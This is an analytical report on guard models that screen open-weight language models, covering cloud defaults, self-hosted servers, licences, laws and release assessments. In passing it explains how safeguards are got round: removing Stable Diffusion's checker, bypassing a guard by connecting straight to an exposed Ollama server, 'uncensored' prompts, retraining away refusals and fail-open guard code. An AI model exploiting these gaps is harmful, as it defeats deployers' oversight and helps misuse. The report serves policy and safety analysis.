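Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, which makes it harder to check the answer before the user sees it. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a deployer who checks a complete 600-token answer before showing it has to keep the user waiting for at least 12 seconds. A deployer who streams the text and checks it at the end can delete a dangerous answer from the screen, but the user has had time to read or copy it. Guards that label text as it appears, such as the streaming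 version of Qwen3Guard, reduce this problem. A deployer can also hold back a short passage at a time and release it after a check, which requires more calls to the guard.

The threshold also affects what gets blocked. Mistral gives the example of a children's education site where a user asks for a scary story about monsters that eat people. Shieldstral's score is 0.531, so the site would block the request at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 but allow it at 0.7. A deployer who raises the threshold to reduce complaints about blocked stories would also let through other content with middling scores, including any about weapons, unless each policy has its own threshold.

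With a policy-adaptive guard, the policy may not mention weapons. Mistral's sample for checking several policies at once lists hate speech, harassment, threats of violence, sexually explicit content and the promotion of illegal activities. A request for help with a nerve agent might count as promoting illegal activities, but the deployer would be relying on the guard to classify it correctly from that vague phrase.

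In another of Mistral's examples, Shieldstral gives an insulting and threatening message a score of 0.998 for harassment and 0.798 for threats, but only 0.007 for hate speech. This is intended, but a deployer who asks only about hate speech should not expect the guard to stop anything else. A fixed-taxonomy guard such as Llama Guard 4 is safer in this respect because its standard list already includes indiscriminate weapons.

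Guards can also fail while running, and the calling code determines what happens next. Mistral's sample code for vLLM looks for "yes" and "no" among the guard's 20 most likely next tokens. If it finds neither, it gives both the same low value, which produces a score of exactly 0.5. The code flags only scores above the threshold, which is 0.5 by default, so the item would pass. The Transformers version would instead divide by zero and stop with an error. A model trained to answer "yes" or "no" should rarely have neither word among its likely tokens, but the deployer still has to decide whether to block or allow messages when a guard crashes or takes too long.

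Some deployers use a classifier that takes little compute to choose which messages the guard sees, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss-safeguard. The guard can't catch hazardous messages that the first classifier misses. If the first classifier selects 90% of the hazardous messages and the guard catches 80% of those, the system catches 72% overall.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the company Stability AI, is a precedent for releasing a model with its filter switched on. In August 2022 the company gave the code to just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that Stable Diffusion lacked the filters of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's competing system. Stability AI added a safety classifier when it released the weights to the public later that month.

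Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the classifier as "included by default in the overall software package" and its parameters as easy to adjust. The stated purpose was to remove images that the user might not want, which helps explain why the company let users adjust the filter. But a filter meant to protect other people from the user cannot depend on the user's preferences.

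The checker examined the finished image and replaced it with a blank one if it found the content offensive. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reports that users could remove the checker with a very small code change, and that people shared tutorials on Reddit, including one advertised as taking five seconds. The tutorials show that removal was easy and that there was some demand for it, but the paper does not estimate how many users removed the checker.

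Some users had legitimate reasons to avoid the checker. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) did not use it to study inappropriate images because it flagged too many harmless ones, but considered it suitable for warning users. People who kept it on also got limited protection. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues found that it targeted sexual content and ignored violence, and that disturbing images could easily get past it. They also criticised its poor documentation, which made it hard for developers to understand or fix these gaps.

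The filter also did not stop determined misuse in the area it covered. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People who run the model themselves to make such images control both the weights and the filter.

The default still had some lasting effect. Users who never looked for the setting would have kept the filter, and *DiffGuard* (2024) describes the checker as still available through diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image models, and as the only open-source option made for this type of model. Developers of text models could copy this approach by releasing a package that starts a guard along with the main model. Anyone could still switch it off, but a deployer with no strong view would have a guard by default. The extra memory would be a bigger obstacle than it was for Stable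 Diffusion, since many guards are language models with billions of parameters.

### Whether a filter that users can disable is still useful

Casper and colleagues describe 16 open problems for technical safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight models. They consider only safeguards that can be applied to an open-weight release and that users cannot trivially disable. They see value in releasing filters, but exclude them because they are "trivial for users with access to the model to disable". The paper concentrates on other measures, such as keeping hazardous material out of the training data and making models harder to retrain for harmful purposes.

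The paper excludes ordinary refusal training as well as filters, and states that the strategies it excludes may still be crucial for managing risk. The exclusion of filters shows only that a developer cannot rely on them once other people have the weights.

Here, "users with access to the model" means people who have the weights. The student using the chemistry tutor has access only to a website. If the company runs a guard on its server, the student can try to fool it but cannot switch it off, just as on a closed service. A person who downloads the same model at home is both user and deployer, and can choose not to install a guard. Henderson and colleagues similarly call filters an integral part of a safe release, but say they are more effective when users can reach the model only through a company's interface.

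A dedicated guard can also work better than the alternatives for a deployer who wants protection. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration* reports that in the company's tests, Llama Guard moderated inputs and outputs significantly better than the self-check method in NVIDIA's guardrails toolkit. The self-check method prompts a language model to judge whether a message is acceptable. Llama Guard is Meta's model, but the toolkit is NVIDIA's, so the tests were not independent.

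The guard then protects against misuse by the deployer's customers but not by the deployer. It can stop a student from getting dangerous instructions through the tutor, or an attacker who has no other way to use the model. An attacker with suitable hardware can download the weights instead, and one without it can look for an inference provider that does not run a guard.

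## Who runs guard models

Cloud platforms publish their default settings, so it is fairly easy to find out whether they screen what users ask an open-weight model. It is much harder to find out what companies and private users do on their own machines, because the evidence comes from product features, internet scans and download counts, none of which were designed to measure guard use.

### Inference providers and cloud platforms

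A provider's default applies to every customer who does not change it, so one large provider's default can cover more people than thousands of decisions by small deployers.

Of the three largest cloud platforms, Microsoft has the strongest default. It assigns a standard guardrail to the models it sells through Foundry, its platform for AI models, except audio models. Classifiers check prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, among other things. Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch these checks off. The rule applies to both open-weight and closed models, but only if Microsoft sells them. A customer who installs an open-weight model on an ordinary server rented from Microsoft would still have to add a guard.

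Foundry's older portal, which Microsoft calls "classic", gives customers more freedom. Microsoft applies default safety settings there too, for every Foundry model except audio models. But according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, customers can disable the filter for a single endpoint (the address to which an application sends its requests) during or after setup. The filter also does not run if the customer reaches the model through an interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API, so a company that changes interfaces for an unrelated reason could lose its filter unintentionally.

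Customers can weaken the newer system too, without switching it off. If a customer attaches a guardrail to an agent (a program in which the model uses tools), it completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail, even if the agent's is more lenient. Microsoft's explanation of the severity settings is also contradictory and could lead customers to choose the weakest filter by mistake. It describes "high" as the most restrictive setting, but at this setting the filter flags only the most severe content and so lets the most through.

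Google used to screen the inputs and outputs of Llama models by default but later stopped. An unofficial copy of its 2024 documentation, *Llama models*, describes a setting that ran Llama Guard on both unless the customer turned it off. Google Cloud's *Fully-managed Llama models*, last updated in September 2025, states that the managed service for Llama 4 does not use Llama Guard, "unlike previous versions". A customer who wants the guard has to deploy it separately and send it the inputs and outputs.

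Google gives no reason for the change, but it mentions a mismatch between the two models. Llama 4 accepts longer inputs than Llama Guard and up to three images per request, while Llama Guard can process only one image, at the start of the prompt. If Google had kept the guard on, it would have had to either reject some requests that Llama 4 could handle or let them through unchecked. Other providers could face the same problem whenever a main model gains abilities that its guard lacks.

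Google also sells a screening service called Model Armor. Customers can turn it on for a whole project or for individual requests, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, but this integration covers Google's closed Gemini models. Customers can connect Model Armor to other models through a general web interface. Google Cloud notes that it then only detects and reports violations, so the customer's own code has to block them.

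Screening is optional on Amazon Bedrock, the model platform run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, but a customer can make it compulsory across its own organisation. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*, the customer must create a guardrail in every region where it should apply, then enforce it across accounts. Customers can also apply a guardrail automatically to all calls from a single account and choose which models to include or exclude.

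A Bedrock administrator can also write an access rule that requires a specific guardrail, an option AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025). Without such a rule, anyone in the company who can call the model can leave out the guardrail, the monitoring company Datadog warns in *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*.

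Bedrock's guardrails also work with models that customers host themselves. A company that runs downloaded weights can therefore rent a filter from Amazon and save the memory needed to run its own guard model. However, it would have to send its users' text to Amazon, and some companies host their own models to avoid sending data to anyone else.

Groq and Together AI, inference providers best known for running open-weight models, offer guards as extra models that customers can call. Groq's *Content Moderation* lists gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and two very small models that detect prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. The document describes no check that runs by default.

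Together AI's arrangement is simpler. The customer adds one parameter to a request, and Llama Guard filters the answers from any of more than 100 models. An optional guard can hardly be easier to use, but the customer still has to know about the parameter and add it. The published example is old and uses the first Llama Guard with a Llama 2 model.

Later guards are harder to use on Together AI. In October 2025, Together AI's *Llama Guard 4 12B* listed the guard as unavailable on the company's serverless service, where customers share machines and pay by the token. Its *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision Turbo* directs customers to a dedicated endpoint, which is computing capacity rented for their own use. A small app that pays for its main model by the token might then spend more on the guard than on that model. Together AI also offers VirtueGuard, another company's guard, with an advertised response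 time of 8 milliseconds.

Meta's *Moderations* describes Llama Guard as a separate endpoint that developers can use to check prompts and answers. Even Meta, which develops the guard, does not present it as an automatic part of its own Llama API.

A deployer who rents a guard also depends on the provider to keep offering it. According to Groq's *Model Deprecation*, Groq shut down Llama Guard 3 in June 2025 and recommended Llama Guard 4, then shut down Llama Guard 4 on 5 March 2026 and recommended gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Customers had 23 days' notice of the second shutdown. To switch to the recommended replacement, they had to supply a written policy as well as change the model's name in their code. Requests to a retired model return an error, and an application that treated that error as a pass would have kept answering users without screening.

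The table summarises these arrangements. It does not cover Fireworks, Cloudflare or OpenRouter, which also sell access to open-weight models.

| Service | Screening | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | On by default for models Microsoft sells | Apply for approval to switch it off |
| Microsoft Foundry (classic) | On by default | Switch it off for any endpoint |
| Amazon Bedrock | Optional | Create a guardrail and enforce it |
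| Google's managed Llama 4 (September 2025) | No Llama Guard | Deploy Llama Guard separately |
| Groq | Optional | Call a guard as a separate model |
| Together AI | Optional | Add a parameter or call a guard |
| Meta's Llama API | Optional | Call the moderation endpoint |

A filter that is on by default may still not screen specifically for CBRN hazards. Microsoft's list of risks has no such category. The classic documentation places weapons under violence and rates text as safe if violent terms appear in a scientific or medical context. This rule prevents needless blocks for toxicology students, but it might also let through a hazardous request written in technical language.

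Amazon's filters are similar. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) lists filters for hate, violence, sexual content, insults and misconduct. Bedrock customers can also define topics to deny, so they could block nerve agents if they thought to add them. VirtueGuard and Llama Guard 4 have a category for indiscriminate weapons, but customers have to choose to use them. The platform with the strongest default has no dedicated weapons category.

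### Companies and app makers

Many companies build products on open-weight models, and outsiders can rarely tell which products include a guard. When a chatbot declines a request, the user usually cannot tell whether the main model refused or a guard blocked the message. Identical wording in every refusal suggests a guard, but a main model can also learn a stock phrase.

Surveys could help measure the use of guard models, but only with precise questions, because "guardrails" can mean many things. Bedrock's guardrails can redact personal information, block particular words, and check whether an answer matches its sources. Microsoft's can detect copyrighted text. A company that uses only these functions could truthfully report that it has guardrails, even though nothing in its product would detect a request for help with a weapon. A survey would have to ask which classifier a company runs,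 whether it checks prompts, answers or both, and which categories it blocks.

Researchers can also search public code for the names of guards or for calls to moderation services. This would count many tutorials and abandoned experiments, along with some programs that call a guard but do nothing with the result. It would miss most commercial products, whose code is private, and guards that leave no trace in the application's code, such as a Bedrock guardrail that an administrator enforces for a whole account.

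Commercial products built around guards provide some indirect evidence of their use. AWS has added several ways to make guardrails compulsory, and Datadog has an automated check for access rules that do not require one. Companies seldom build such tools for a feature that nobody uses, so at least some large customers probably enforce guardrails. But Datadog would have little reason to offer its check if every customer included the requirement. AWS and Microsoft could calculate from their records what share of requests pass through a filter, since those requests run on their servers.

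OpenAI tested its guard model gpt-oss-safeguard before release with SafetyKit, Tomoro and the chat platform Discord, but its announcement does not mention whether any of them went on to use it in a product. The guard can check both people's posts and an AI model's answers, and Discord may be more interested in checking posts because its users mostly write to each other. Even a confirmed user of gpt-oss-safeguard may therefore not be using it to protect an open-weight model.

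This evidence is not enough to estimate, even roughly, what share of companies run a guard. It suggests that large companies on cloud platforms have the easiest access to guards and the most tools to enforce their use. A start-up that runs vLLM on a rented server has to do more of the work itself, probably with fewer people.

### Private users and small self-hosters

Ollama, a program for running models locally, normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but many owners open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for these open servers together with Censys, a company that scans the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (2026) reports 175,108 different open hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

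These hosts were not all online at once. The scans recorded 36% of them only once, while about 13% produced nearly 76% of all observations, so the lasting population is closer to 23,000 hosts. The total may also count some machines more than once, since home internet connections often change address.

The hosts are a mix of home computers and professional servers. By one classification, 56% were on fixed telecom networks, which include home internet providers. By another, telecom and residential networks made up 32%, and the largest cloud companies made up another 32%. The researchers could not classify 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. The results therefore do not describe private users alone.

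The study's most direct evidence about safeguards comes from system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. At least 201 hosts, about one in 870, used standard "uncensored" prompts that told the model to drop its safety restrictions. The true share could be much higher because the researchers could read only the prompts that servers revealed in their responses.

These prompts are also not evidence of whether a host runs a guard model. They are written to overcome the main model's own refusals, and an operator could use one and still check the answers with a guard, however unlikely that is. An ordinary system prompt does not mean that the host has a guard. SentinelLABS does not report how many hosts run guards.

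A later scan could provide an estimate of guard model use, because exposed hosts reveal which models they have installed. Researchers could search these lists for names such as Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. They would have to check individual models, since a ranking by model family could group Llama Guard with other Llama models. The estimate would still be imprecise, because some owners install a guard and never connect it to anything, and others run the guard on a different machine.

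An owner's guard model may not screen requests from strangers who find an open server. If the owner's chatbot calls the guard, anyone who connects directly to the Ollama server bypasses it. A filtering proxy would prevent this, but an owner careful enough to set one up would probably not have left the server open. Outsiders can therefore probably use most of the exposed hosts without a guard.

Open servers give an attacker without suitable hardware another way to avoid screening, and the owner pays for the electricity. In a news report on LexisNexis, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne described people using this surplus capacity for both legitimate and obviously criminal purposes. Hosted services without a default guard may be less permissive than an abandoned Ollama server, because the company can still watch for abuse and close accounts.

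The models on these hosts are mostly modest. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26% of hosts, and the three most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. A small and fairly old model is probably much less useful than a leading one to someone who wants help with a weapon. The researchers were more concerned about spam, phishing and attacks through the tools that nearly half of the hosts gave their models.

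The study also gives some evidence on whether self-hosters have enough memory for a guard. The average number of installed models rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year. Installed models take up disk space, not graphics memory, so this alone does not show that a guard would fit. But a group of about 5,000 capable and reliable hosts were running 1.8 models on average. Many of these operators could run a second model, and some evidently already do. The others may have less room, since about 72% of the model formats recorded used 4-bit compression, which people choose mainly to fit a model into limited memory.

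An earlier scan, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found about 10,600 open instances and sent each two questions, one about its purpose and one about its prompt. About 1,500 answered at least one. The larger count of 175,108 accumulated over 293 days, so the difference between the two counts does not measure growth. The answers are not evidence that guards were missing, because a well-designed guard would not block such harmless questions. A scan that sent hazardous questions would be more informative, but it would raise legal and ethical problems because the servers' owners had not agreed to take part.

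None of these scans can detect people who keep Ollama's default setting. These users can easily get a guard, since OpenAI gives instructions for downloading and running gpt-oss-safeguard in Ollama. But if someone uses a model alone, the guard would mostly check their own requests. A guard makes more sense for a parent, a club that shares a server, or someone whose model reads documents from strangers.

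### What download counts can and cannot measure

The guard model *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* had 166 downloads on 5 August 2026, one day after its release, and no inference provider offered it. This count isn't comparable with the 3 million monthly downloads that Casper and colleagues report for gpt-oss-120b, because it covers a single day rather than a full month. Neither figure measures how many people use Shieldstral now.

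A fairer comparison would be between a guard and the model it was derived from, such as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-20b, over the same month. Even this would not show how many deployments have a guard.

Some downloads do not lead to deployment. Researchers download guards to test them, as Harsh and colleagues did with 14, and developers use them to label training data. An automated system may also download the same weights again each time it starts a new server. Other uses hardly appear in download counts. A company can download a guard once and copy it to all its machines, and a customer who rents a guard from Groq never downloads it. People also publish compressed copies of a model under their own names, and Shieldstral had two such copies on its first day.

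These problems also affect main models, but not necessarily to the same degree. Suppose one provider downloads a main model and a guard once each and uses them to serve a million people, while another 10,000 people download only the main model to use at home. The guard is then running for about 99% of the main model's users. But the main model has 10,001 downloads and the guard has one, so comparing downloads would make the guard look almost unused.

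Download counts can also overstate how much protection a guard provides, since a thousand researchers might download it for experiments while no provider uses it. The share of requests that pass through a guard would be a much better measure, but no one can observe it across all copies of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues list tracing models after release among the field's open technical problems.

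### Organisations that promote adoption

ROOST, the online-safety organisation that helped OpenAI prepare the guide to gpt-oss-safeguard, also worked with OpenAI for several months before the release to find out what developers needed, and it tested the model. On the day of the release, it started the ROOST Model Community, where researchers and people who work in online safety share test results, feedback on open models and advice on using them to moderate content.

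This kind of help could matter most for policy-adaptive guards, because a small company is unlikely to employ someone who can define the boundary between legitimate and dangerous questions about pathogens. A specialist could write and test one policy for many deployers to use. But publishing a weapons policy would also show attackers what the guard is meant to detect.

Mistral released Shieldstral as a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which also includes NVIDIA. Mistral mentions the alliance only briefly and describes no commitment by its members to run guards. OpenAI's account of the ROOST community likewise includes no adoption target or count of deployers. Both developers offer their guards under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies use them in commercial products without paying.

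Free guard models and good instructions mainly help deployers who already want a guard. They do less to persuade a provider that expects its customers to choose their own filters.

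## Whether developers and laws count an optional classifier as a safeguard

A developer has to decide whether an open-weight model is safe enough to release before it can know how many deployers will run a safety classifier. The cautious assumption is that none will, and OpenAI in effect assumed this when it assessed its gpt-oss models in 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported its model's safety both with and without a filter, and advised other hosts to add one.

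### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests of retrained versions as well as the released one, because attackers can retrain an open model and nobody can recall it. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on the tests, that an attacker would not use the version those figures describe.

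The team therefore attacked gpt-oss-120b themselves. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, which did not noticeably reduce its general abilities. They also trained it on biology data and on searching the web. They assumed the attacker would be a skilled group with millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

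OpenAI compared the results with the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. On long written questions about making such threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not reach High. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

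The team measured what the retrained model could do with a browser and no outside safety classifier. OpenAI's own classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, came out more than two months after the release, although deployers could already have used others, such as Llama Guard.

OpenAI's model card mentions outside safeguards only as something for deployers to add. OpenAI warns that some deployers will need extra safeguards to match the protection in its own products. It also tells developers not to show users the model's reasoning without filtering or summarising it, because OpenAI did not train the reasoning to follow its safety policies. OpenAI chose the name "model card" over "system card" because other people would build the systems around the model.

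OpenAI also considered how much the release would add to what was already available. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model, such as DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3, scored close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI could do little after publication. They did not retrain the rival models, so they probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But they warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added little.

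It is less clear what OpenAI would do with an open model that reached High. Wallace and colleagues leave the final release decision to a wider process that considers "available safeguards", so the company's policy does not rule out counting a guard. OpenAI has already released a closed model that it treated as High in biology, ChatGPT Agent, and its framework requires sufficient safeguards for such models. The team expects open models to need new approaches, such as methods that prevent people from retraining a model for certain tasks and better defences in society at large. It does not include a separate classifier among its examples.

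### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

The developer's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the filter on the company's official service. After each exchange, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a written policy of 11 rules. DeepSeek-V3 outputs its reasoning and any rules the answer breaks, and the service then decides whether to retract the exchange. This second stage works much like a policy-adaptive guard, but it uses a general-purpose model.

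DeepSeek tested the system on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, covering 28 kinds of harm. GPT-4o graded each answer as unsafe, safe or a refusal. DeepSeek then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, texts written to get past a model's refusals. It ran the same tests on DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers under jailbreak | Refusals under jailbreak |
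|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |

On plain questions, the filter removed about two thirds of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers. Under jailbreaks it removed 95% of them, even though the model's own refusals had almost completely failed. DeepSeek-V3 both wrote and reviewed its answers, and it evidently flagged many of them as unsafe.

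On plain questions, the share of answers that were safe and also addressed the question fell moderately, from about 69% to 64%. But every question in the set concerned a sensitive subject, so the results do not show how often the filter would block ordinary users.

An independent paper, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), also found that the model gave harmful answers to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts, and found some evidence that it was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3. The unfiltered model's weakness is therefore not limited to DeepSeek's own questions.

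The figures give little information about weapons. One of the 11 rules forbids advice on making weapons and controlled biochemicals, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports a single result for all illegal activity, where unsafe answers fell from 28.9% to 6.6%. The keyword stage is also a problem for CBRN hazards, because DeepSeek-V3 never reviews a request that a trained biologist phrases without any of the listed words.

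DeepSeek also reports that its average score on six public safety benchmarks rises from 85.9% to 95.0% with the filter. The whole difference comes from HarmBench, where the score rises from 35.0% to 89.3%. DeepSeek attributes its model's poor HarmBench result to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. Someone who read only the average could therefore mistake better copyright protection for better protection against dangerous requests.

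DeepSeek recommends that developers who offer the model as a service add a similar system, and it prints the review policy in full so they can copy it. It also acknowledges that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because local copies lack such a filter. The 25.2% and 85.9% figures apply to anyone who downloads the weights without adding a filter.

### Meta and Mistral

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out two risk ratings. Meta first tests a version of the model without safety mitigations, then judges the risk that remains with the mitigations in place, given the planned deployment, which may be an open release. Meta applies the same standards to open models, controlled API access and closed models.

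A rating for one kind of deployment therefore does not automatically carry over to another. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rates that model as "moderate or lower risk" for use within the company's own Meta AI service, based on its test results and mitigations. If Meta later published the weights of a closed model, the framework would require it to update the model's report. A filter that runs on Meta's servers could help justify the rating for Meta AI but not a rating for the published weights.

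Meta's model cards for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 advise against deploying the models in isolation and recommend additional safeguards such as Llama Guard. Meta therefore treats such a classifier as part of a responsible product, but it only advises deployers to use one.

Mistral stated in the model card for Mistral 7B Instruct, released in 2023, that the model had no moderation mechanisms. According to *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank CFG, by mid-2025 Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further testing of dangerous capabilities. CFG also criticised Meta for releasing Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral has since released Shieldstral, a guard model that gives deployers a better tool but does not address CFG's criticism of Mistral's testing, because it provides no information about what the main model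 can do.

### What the licences require of deployers

A developer could require anyone using its model to run a guard. The licences for the best-known open-weight models do not require this, although some prohibit work on weapons.

| Model | Terms | Rule on weapons | Guard required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's community licence and acceptable use policy | Bans weapons development, including chemical and biological weapons | No |
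| Gemma 3, from Google | Google's terms and prohibited use policy | Bans dangerous and illegal activities in general | No |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy | Requires users to obey the law | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT licence | None | No |

Meta and Google also forbid users from circumventing safety measures. This rule might apply to a customer who tricks a chatbot's filter, or to someone who trains away a model's refusals. It would be hard to apply to a deployer who never installed a classifier, since there was none to circumvent.

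Normally, only the developer can enforce these terms. Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks them and require them to delete the model. But it first has to find out about the breach, which is rarely possible with private copies. Someone trying to build a biological weapon is already committing a serious crime, so the risk of losing a software licence is unlikely to stop them.

Licence terms could have more effect on inference providers, which operate openly and are easy to identify. A developer could require every provider above a certain size to screen for CBRN requests, and could check compliance by sending test prompts. Meta already sets a size limit, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate Llama licence. A screening rule would not reach private users, and providers might switch to a model with an MIT licence to avoid it.

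### The EU Code of Practice and US state law

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

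The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta declined. Its safety and security chapter lists CBRN weapons among the risks that signatories must always assess, and allows them to release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable.

The Code requires safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and retraining attacks. Signatories must also consider how they release and distribute the model. The Code's examples of possible safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and offering tools that other people can use to reduce the risk.

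A downloadable guard fits the last example well, so a signatory could reasonably list it among its safeguards. It would be much harder to argue that the guard is enough on its own, because safeguards under the Code should be robust and an attacker can choose not to run the guard. If a model would pose an unacceptable CBRN risk without a guard, its developer would probably need another safeguard before releasing the weights.

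The duties also fall mainly on the developer. A company that only hosts someone else's model does not have to run a guard under these rules, even though it is often in the best position to do so.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with CBRN weapons. The law covers open releases, but it lets companies choose their safeguards and does not require a safety classifier.

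SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer might therefore face penalties if it claimed that a filter made its open model safe while knowing that most copies ran without one. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies mainly on published frameworks and reporting.

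Many open-weight models may fall below the thresholds in these laws. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At a typical rate of about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per processor, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of California's. This comparison is rough because the laws also count some computing outside the main training run. Still, a model can evidently be capable enough to need a worst-case test without automatically triggering either law's strictest duties.

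### How much credit an optional guard deserves

Some people argue that a developer should count only safeguards that survive modification of the model. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a policy paper on biological risk, accepts that classifiers and refusal training can stop most unsophisticated users of a closed model, because every query passes through a system the company controls. It argues that open-weight models "have no such layer". This is true of private copies, but DeepSeek's own service runs an open-weight model behind a filter. The argument is still strong for release decisions, because published weights also reach people who will run them privately.

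CFG argues for releasing weights only when there is credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks effectively. An optional guard does poorly by this standard because the developer can show how well it performs in a test but not how many deployers use it. Counting the guard as a safeguard would also create a bad incentive, because a company could then justify a more dangerous release without persuading any deployer to use the guard.

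An optional classifier arguably deserves some credit because no safeguard works perfectly. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an overview from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends combining protections in the model, in the system around it and in society, such as controls on laboratory supplies. If these protections fail for different reasons, one can catch what another misses, as DeepSeek's filter did during jailbreak attempts.

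But this reasoning assumes that the failures are independent. They may be at least partly independent for a customer of a hosted service, but not for someone who has the weights, because the same person can train away the refusals and leave out the guard. The Frontier Model Forum itself notes that refusal training may be less robust in open-weight models, and that one company's safeguards can become obsolete once others release similar models without any. It considers protections in society especially important in that situation.

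A safeguard that people can undo may still be worth having if undoing it takes work. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay on bioweapons risk, guesses that removing dangerous virology data from a model's training could cut the risk by a factor of two or three, even though terrorists could retrain the model on the same data. An optional classifier takes less work to avoid, because a private user can simply not run it. The essay recommends classifiers only for models whose weights remain private.

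A safeguard isn't necessarily useful just because it survives modification, either. OpenAI cut several sets of biology-related training data for gpt-oss by about half. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without this reduction, the two did about equally well on biology tests. An attacker could not simply switch off the reduction, because it was built into the weights, but it seems to have had little effect. A guard on a popular service might well prevent more misuse than a permanent safeguard of this kind.

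The disagreement is partly about what a release assessment should measure. OpenAI's test estimates what a capable attacker could do in the worst case, which an optional guard does not reduce. An estimate of expected harm would also include less determined people, some of whom will use whatever chatbot is convenient.

Suppose 60% of the people who ask open-weight models for help with a weapon use a service with a safety classifier, the classifier blocks 80% of them, and a quarter of those blocked give up. The classifier then stops 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.25, or 12%, of all these people. If everyone it blocked moved to a service without a classifier, it would stop nobody. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the example shows that even a very accurate classifier prevents little misuse if a copy of the model without one is easy to find.

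A developer could avoid guessing by assessing each form of release separately. It could count the guard as a safeguard on its own service and at any provider that has agreed to run one and allows checks, much as Meta rates a model for a particular deployment. The decision to publish the weights would then depend on how dangerous the model is without a guard.

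## Weapons categories and the detection of plainly worded requests

A guard model can help against weapons misuse only if its policy covers weapons and it recognises the requests that the policy prohibits. Meta's guard has a category that names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while NVIDIA's closest category is about guns. Mistral tested ten guards on texts about weapons of mass destruction. Their F1 scores ranged from 36% to 97%, but the design of the test probably accounts for much of that range.

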